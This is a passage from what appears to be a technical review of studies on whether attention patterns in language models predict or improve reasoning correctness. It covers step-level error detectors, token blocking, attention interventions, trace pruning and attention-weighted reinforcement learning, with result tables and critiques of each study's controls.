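| AQuA (algebra) | 53.5% | 60.0% | 69.4% |
| Mathematical olympiads | 69.1% | 76.4% | 75.9% |
| Chinese school exams | 66.2% | 69.1% | 70.9% |

On the olympiad problems, including the trace did not improve the prediction. The probe must have relied mainly on information about the problem, such as its difficulty for the model. Attention contains similar information. When van Dijk measured divergence only over the prompt, the AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.767, compared with 0.871 over the answer. A detector based on difficulty can help decide which questions need checking, but it cannot distinguish right from wrong solutions to the same question.

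Output probabilities can also be more informative when researchers track them through the trace. *STEP* (2026) applies to questions with a fixed set of possible answers and measures the probability of each answer after every reasoning step. Its scores need no training and had a higher AUROC than baselines across several benchmarks and two models. The best version gives later steps more weight. Attention scores should have to outperform both this kind of signal and the token entropy of a finished answer.

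### Tests on single steps

The one-deduction PrOntoQA puzzles come closest of the tests so far to testing a single reasoning step, but a program wrote the statement and the model only had to judge it. A detector needs labels for individual steps to find errors inside a trace.

*Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and Hong, 2026) created such a dataset by pairing the same question and earlier steps with either a true or a false next step. In one example, the true step is that coral polyps catch plankton with their tentacles, and the false step is that they photosynthesize. The researchers trained a separate probe on each attention head's output at the last token. The best probes classified up to 85% of validation steps correctly. This result is promising, but 85% is the maximum over many heads, so part of it may be luck. The probe could also have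 relied on the values a head retrieved, even if the head's attention was the same for true and false steps.

Other step-level detectors do not use attention weights either:

- *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) averages the internal vectors of a step's tokens and follows this average from layer to layer. It fluctuated more in factually wrong steps, especially in the middle and later layers. The difference remained among steps of similar complexity.
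- *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) maps how features inside the model influence one another. In one arithmetic problem, the model misread a minus sign and got −42. The classifier flagged this step, and strengthening a feature associated with multiplication corrected it.

Xu and colleagues compared reasoning steps using attention combined with gradients. They described how right and wrong traces differed but did not test a detector on new traces.

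A direct test of attention weights could use the solutions in ProcessBench, where people have marked the first wrong step. A researcher could run the solutions through a model, calculate the spread or divergence for each step, and compare first errors with correct steps at similar positions in other solutions. The positions need to be similar because later steps have more text to attend to. The score would then have to predict errors better than the step's average token probability and its length do, on problems the researcher had not used to choose the heads.

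## Does changing attention change whether the reasoning is correct?

Sharp attention and correct answers may be correlated only because both are more common when a question is easy or the model is confident. An intervention rules out this explanation by changing the attention while keeping the question the same.

What an experiment can show depends on what the researchers change. Changing the attention weights directly, as Spiegel and colleagues did on AttentionSpan, tests whether attention affects the answer. Deleting tokens that receive little attention also removes their value vectors, so it tests whether attention scores can identify text that the model does better without. Using attention to guide training tests whether the scores can identify tokens worth learning from. The self-reading study used attention in a similar way, to choose examples for steering.

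All these experiments need a comparison that makes the same change at randomly chosen tokens, because if a model only narrowly fails a question, almost any disturbance may lead it to the right answer. Random tokens may lie in different parts of the text from the selected ones, so the best comparison uses tokens at similar positions.

### Blocking tokens in worked examples

The worked examples in a prompt can mislead a model. In *Don't Take Things Out of Context*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 8B a problem about 6 jars of sprinkles, each enough for 8 cupcakes. The prompt included an example about jars that each hold 160 quarters, and the model multiplied 6 by 160. The researchers suspect that such errors come from tokens that influence the output before they contain much information from the surrounding words.

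Their method looks for these tokens in every layer. It averages over heads the weight that each example token gives to itself, and blocks the token if

A[i, i] > λ / i

Here i is the token's place in its example and λ is 1. The fiftieth token is blocked if it gives itself an attention weight above 0.02, the weight it would get if attention were spread evenly over the example so far. Blocking a token sets the weight it gets from the predicting position to 0 in all heads of that layer. The rule never blocks the first token of the prompt, because that token is an attention sink. The rule doesn't take into account how much attention a token gets from the predicting position, so a distracting "160" is blocked only if it attends strongly to itself.

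With one example in the prompt, the method blocked about 16% of the example's tokens in Llama 3 8B. The tokens it blocked most often were equals signs and the brackets that mark calculations in GSM8K. The table shows accuracy without and with blocking when the prompt has four examples.

| Benchmark | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 40.9%, 46.9% | 66.1%, 66.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 70.3%, 71.2% | 91.3%, 91.3% |
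| CommonsenseQA | 71.2%, 74.3% | 77.3%, 78.6% |
| Working out dates | 64.0%, 65.6% | 87.6%, 88.0% |
| Joining the last letters of words | 58.7%, 62.0% | 84.0%, 85.3% |

The smaller model's gain on AQuA is 15 of 254 questions. GPT-Neo, an older model, gained even more there, from 22.8% to 36.2%, but it solved under 3% of GSM8K with or without blocking. AQuA offers five options per question, so blocking may have changed which letter GPT-Neo tends to pick without improving its algebra.

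Yan and colleagues also collected 347 GSM8K questions that Llama 3 8B solved with over 90% of 45 different examples, and paired each question with an example that had made the model fail. Blocking the selected tokens notably improved accuracy on this set. Blocking all attention to the example also reduced the distraction, but it lowered accuracy on 146 questions that the model had always solved, and the model wrote out its reasoning less often.

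Selective blocking is therefore better than ignoring the example altogether. But the set of 347 included only questions the model had failed, so accuracy could only rise, and the model had solved these questions with nearly every other example. Blocking the same number of random tokens might also have corrected many of the answers, but the study did not test this.

### Linking rules to their labels

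Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention*, used prompts that label each premise, for example as "Rule14", and show the model how to cite these labels in its proofs. In the last layer of Qwen3-8B, they saw three types of head:

- In anchor heads, each token attends mainly to itself.
- In copy heads, a repeated phrase attends word by word to its earlier occurrence, which produces short diagonal lines in the map.
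- In aggregation heads, many later tokens attend to the same earlier token, which produces vertical lines.

The method finds anchor and copy heads automatically by marking every attention weight above 0.04 and calculating how often the next entry along the diagonal is also marked. It selects heads where this share exceeds 0.3, which made up 7% to 20% of the total. In these heads, it changes the logits between labels and the text of the rules. It adds the head's median logit where a label attends to its own rule, and can set the logit to minus infinity where a label attends to another rule. Adding the median is meant to strengthen the link between a label and its rule, but weakens it if the median is negative.

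The changes apply only while the model reads the prompt. Each label comes before its rule, so the causal mask prevents the label from attending to the rule's text. The strengthened links can therefore act only where a label appears again in the prompt, in the solutions of the worked examples. They can affect the model's own proof only through what the model stored while reading the prompt.

The table shows accuracy without and with the intervention. The PrOntoQA puzzles here require five deductions each.

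| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen3-32B | OLMo-2 32B | Phi-4 (14B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 600 | 79.7%, 82.5% | 65.0%, 67.5% | 76.3%, 76.3% |
| PrOntoQA | 500 | 99.2%, 99.4% | 92.6%, 93.0% | 99.4%, 99.0% |
| Logical Deduction | 300 | 88.0%, 89.7% | 51.3%, 54.3% | 91.7%, 92.3% |
| FOLIO | 204 | 69.6%, 71.1% | 64.2%, 64.2% | 70.6%, 72.1% |

The largest percentage-point gain, for OLMo-2 on Logical Deduction, amounts to nine more questions answered correctly. With a more compact prompt, accuracy rose in 14 of 15 comparisons, usually by about a percentage point or less.

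The choice of heads seems less important. Making the same changes in every head, or only in aggregation heads, also improved the results of both 32-billion-parameter models, although changing anchor and copy heads gave more consistent gains across models. Nguyen and colleagues did not report what happens when labels are linked to the wrong rules, which would show whether the correct links matter. Their method also gives the model information about which words belong to which label, which they worked out themselves, so a gain does not mean that weak links caused the original errors.

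### Restoring attention after typing errors

A more direct test gives a model the attention pattern from a run in which the question was easier to read. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added typing errors to 10% of the words in GSM8K questions. Misspelled words often split into unusual tokens, which received disproportionate attention.

The researchers then ran each model on the misspelled question but replaced its attention logits with those from the correctly spelled version, matching up the tokens as well as they could. They also tried replacing only the tokens' initial vectors, and replacing both. The table shows how each replacement changed the number of correct answers per 100 questions.

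| Model | Lost to typing errors | Clean attention | Clean token vectors | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34 | −14 | +19 | +24 |
| Mistral 7B | 24 | −6 | +6 | +13 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22 | −13 | −6 | +10 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14 | −23 | +3 | −7 |

Clean attention alone made every model worse, and the drop was statistically significant in all but Mistral. If a typo changes a number in the question, a model that attends to the right place still retrieves the wrong number. The misspelled fragments also seem to help the model guess the intended words. When Zhu and colleagues reduced attention to tokens with unusual vectors, accuracy on GSM8K fell by as much as 31 points.

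As expected, restoring both the attention and the token vectors recovers much of the loss, because this nearly recreates the original question. The difference between the last two columns is more informative because it shows the effect of clean attention once the token vectors are right. Clean attention increased the number of correct answers by 5, 7 and 16 in three models but reduced the number by 10 in Qwen. With only 100 questions per test, these differences are uncertain, but they suggest that better attention can help when the information it retrieves is sound.

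The amount of misdirected attention predicted errors poorly. Zhu and colleagues took problems containing an irrelevant sentence and misspelled either that sentence or a relevant passage of equal length. Misspelling the relevant passage reduced accuracy by 21 points, while misspelling the irrelevant sentence reduced it by 2.5, although the misspelled fragments drew attention in both cases.

### Attention to the end of thinking

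Reasoning models write an end-of-thinking token between the reasoning trace and the answer. Early-exit methods save time by inserting this token once the model's answer seems settled. In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that some models then keep reasoning in the answer and later write a second end-of-thinking token.

They tested whether this happens because the model attends too little to the inserted token. They added a constant α to the inserted token's attention logit in every head and layer, for every token of the answer. They used α = 4 for the distilled 14B model and α = 2 for the others. Adding 4 multiplies the inserted token's weight before normalization by about 55, so a weight of 0.01 becomes 0.55 / (0.99 + 0.55), or about 0.36.

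The table shows averages over five benchmarks, without and with the added constant. DEER stops when the model is confident in a trial answer, and DynaSoR stops when successive trial answers agree.

| Model and early-exit method | Accuracy | Answers with a second end token | Answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B, DEER | 42.5%, 48.0% | 2.2%, 0.1% | 1,059, 557 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, DynaSoR | 43.2%, 49.1% | 2.5%, 0.0% | 1,127, 386 |
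| R1-Distill-14B, DEER | 73.3%, 75.1% | 16.3%, 3.8% | 1,252, 667 |
| R1-Distill-14B, DynaSoR | 74.0%, 70.0% | 28.4%, 13.0% | 1,761, 1,065 |
| Qwen3-14B, DEER | 82.9%, 82.6% | 1.4%, 0.2% | 917, 832 |
| Qwen3-14B, DynaSoR | 73.3%, 74.5% | 2.9%, 1.5% | 1,786, 1,297 |
| QwQ-32B, DEER | 83.2%, 81.1% | 33.9%, 28.0% | 2,282, 2,213 |
| QwQ-32B, DynaSoR | 84.2%, 80.3% | 22.8%, 14.8% | 2,055, 1,615 |

The change shortened answers in all eight cases, but accuracy rose in four and fell in four. Stopping the extra reasoning can lower accuracy. Before the change, the distilled 14B model with DEER kept reasoning in its answers to 99 MATH-500 problems. After the change, its accuracy on these problems fell from 91.9% to 79.8%, while its accuracy on the other 401 rose from 86.3% to 89.5%. Koh and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning had partly made up for steps that the early exit cut off.

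They also added the constant at other positions. Adding it at the start-of-thinking token, or ten tokens before the inserted one, did not clearly reduce second end tokens. Adding it at the token just before the inserted one made them more frequent. The effect on stopping is therefore specific to the inserted token, not a result of disturbing attention in general. This is good evidence that attention helps control when a model stops reasoning, but changing the text can have much the same effect. With a phrase announcing the answer placed before the end token, the distilled 14B model reached 74.6% with DEER, and only 0.1% of answers had a second end token.

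*Beyond the Opening* (2026) also found that attention affects the length of reasoning, though this experiment did not measure correctness. Traces that began with "First" differed in length from those that began with "Okay". Blocking attention to the opening word at selected positions reduced this difference by 51% to 96%, more than blocking it at regular intervals did.

### Pruning a trace by attention

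Long traces often contain abandoned attempts, and deleting these might help a model concentrate on the useful parts. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Think Clearly*, used attention to decide what to delete:

1. After every 200 tokens (100 for the Llama-based model), insert a message telling the model that time is up and it should summarize, followed by an end-of-thinking token.
2. Record the attention weight from that token to each token in the trace, for every head and layer.
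3. Divide the trace into steps at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and average the weights in each step.
4. Starting with the step that has the lowest average, delete the stored keys and values of a fixed number of tokens.
5. Remove the inserted message and let the model continue.

The deleted tokens remain in the written text, but the model can no longer attend to them. The table shows accuracy without and with pruning. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions.

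| Benchmark | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 87.0%, 87.2% | 81.0%, 83.8% |
| Minerva | 59.9%, 60.5% | 45.9%, 48.1% |
| Chinese entrance exam | 65.8%, 67.1% | 67.1%, 69.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 36.7%, 46.7% | 33.3%, 33.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 23.3%, 36.7% | 13.3%, 23.3% |
| AMC 2023 | 75.0%, 82.5% | 75.0%, 77.5% |
| Average | 57.9%, 63.4% | 52.6%, 55.9% |

Nearly all of the Qwen model's average gain comes from the last three benchmarks, which contain only 100 problems in total. The model solved ten more of these with pruning than without it. The models' output was partly random, and the researchers used only one random seed, so runs with other seeds could give noticeably different results.

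Choi and colleagues did test random deletion, on the two sets of 30 AIME problems.

| What the method deletes | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 correct | 7 correct |
| Random tokens | 11 correct | 10 correct |
| Tokens with the least accumulated attention | 12 correct | 8 correct |
| Tokens in the steps that the end-of-thinking token attends to least | 14 correct | 11 correct |

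On AIME 2025, deleting tokens at random achieved three quarters of the gain from deleting them by attention score. The attention-based method did better on both sets, but its total lead over random deletion was four problems out of 60, too few to establish that attention scores are a good guide to which tokens to delete.

*VAttnPO* (2026) tested a model that reasons about images. It selected the 15% of reasoning tokens written with the most attention to relevant parts of the image and stopped later tokens from attending to them. This lowered the log probability of the model's original answer by about 1.0 standard deviations more than masking random tokens did. The difference was still 0.85 when the comparison tokens had similar positions, so position explains little of the effect. But the test used the model's original answer whether it was right or wrong, so it shows that these tokens influenced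 answers, not that they made them correct.

### Preplan and anchor tokens

In *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) used attention to choose which tokens should count most in training. They averaged the attention maps of the 30% of heads that, on average, attend to the nearest tokens (local heads), and separately averaged those of the 30% that attend furthest back (global heads).

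The windowed attention distance measures how far back the local heads attend from token t, with distances above W counted as W:

distance(t) = A_local[t, 1] × min(t − 1, W) + … + A_local[t, t] × min(0, W)

Future attention influence is the average weight that token s receives from later tokens in the global heads:

influence(s) = average of A_global[t, s] over t from s + 10 to s + 50

In the training experiments, W was 10, so a token more than 10 places back counts as 10 places back. Suppose a proof starts a new sentence with "Wren", and this token gives 0.2 of its attention to itself, 0.3 to the token before it and 0.5 to a token 20 places back. Its distance is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.3. If the next token, "is", gives 0.4 to itself, 0.5 to "Wren" and 0.1 to a token 20 places back, its distance is 1.5. A large change like this marks "Wren" as a preplan token, one that introduces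 a new phrase or step.

Anchor tokens are tokens with high future influence. If "transparent" occurs 12 tokens before the end of the text, only the last three tokens count towards its influence. If the weights from these tokens are 0.10, 0.06 and 0.02, its influence is 0.06.

Across 70 questions, peaks in influence occurred at or just after peaks in distance 53% of the time, compared with 37% when the researchers shuffled the positions. They interpret this as the model looking back to plan a step, then writing the token that later reasoning depends on. In the printed formula, however, the row for "Wren" helps the model predict the word after "Wren", so the model would be looking back too late to plan "Wren". The code may shift the rows to correct for this.

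Li and colleagues also replaced tokens with other likely ones and let the model continue. The new continuation shared fewer content words with the original when the replaced token had high influence (an overlap of 0.53, against 0.63 for low influence). This test changes the text rather than the attention, and replacing a number or a key term would probably change the continuation more than replacing a filler word.

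Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3 models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The standard method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same question and gives every token in an answer equal credit. They multiplied positive credit by 1.5 for the 40% of tokens that ranked highest on one of their measures. A combined version also moved some of an anchor's extra credit to the preplan token before it. The table shows accuracy after training.

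| Tokens with extra credit | Countdown puzzles, 4B model | Mixed questions, 8B model | Mathematics, 4B model | Mathematics, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 48.0% | 37.1% | 39.4% |
| Random | 55.0% | 47.8% | 37.1% | 39.6% |
| Those the model was least sure of | 57.7% | 48.0% | 37.2% | 40.1% |
| Preplan | 59.9% | 50.0% | 38.6% | 41.3% |
| Anchor | 60.4% | 49.6% | 38.2% | 42.1% |
| Preplan and anchor combined | 63.1% | 50.1% | 39.2% | 43.2% |

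Giving extra credit to random tokens worked clearly worse than giving it to tokens chosen by attention in every column, so this result is better controlled than the gains from blocking or pruning. Giving extra credit to the lowest-ranked 40% of tokens reduced the 8B model's mathematics score to 32.5% in the combined version, well below its score with ordinary training.

The size of the gain depends heavily on how many tokens get extra credit. In the combined version, the 8B model scored 43.2% in mathematics with the top 40% of tokens, but only 40.6% with the top 20% and 40.2% with the top 60%. The two lower scores are close to the 40.1% from choosing tokens the model was unsure of, so part of the advantage may come from a lucky choice of percentage.

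Training also changes the whole model, so better answers after training don't show that attention to the anchors made earlier answers correct. Anchors may be the words that carry the content of a solution. One could test this by giving extra credit to numbers and key terms at similar positions, chosen without looking at attention.
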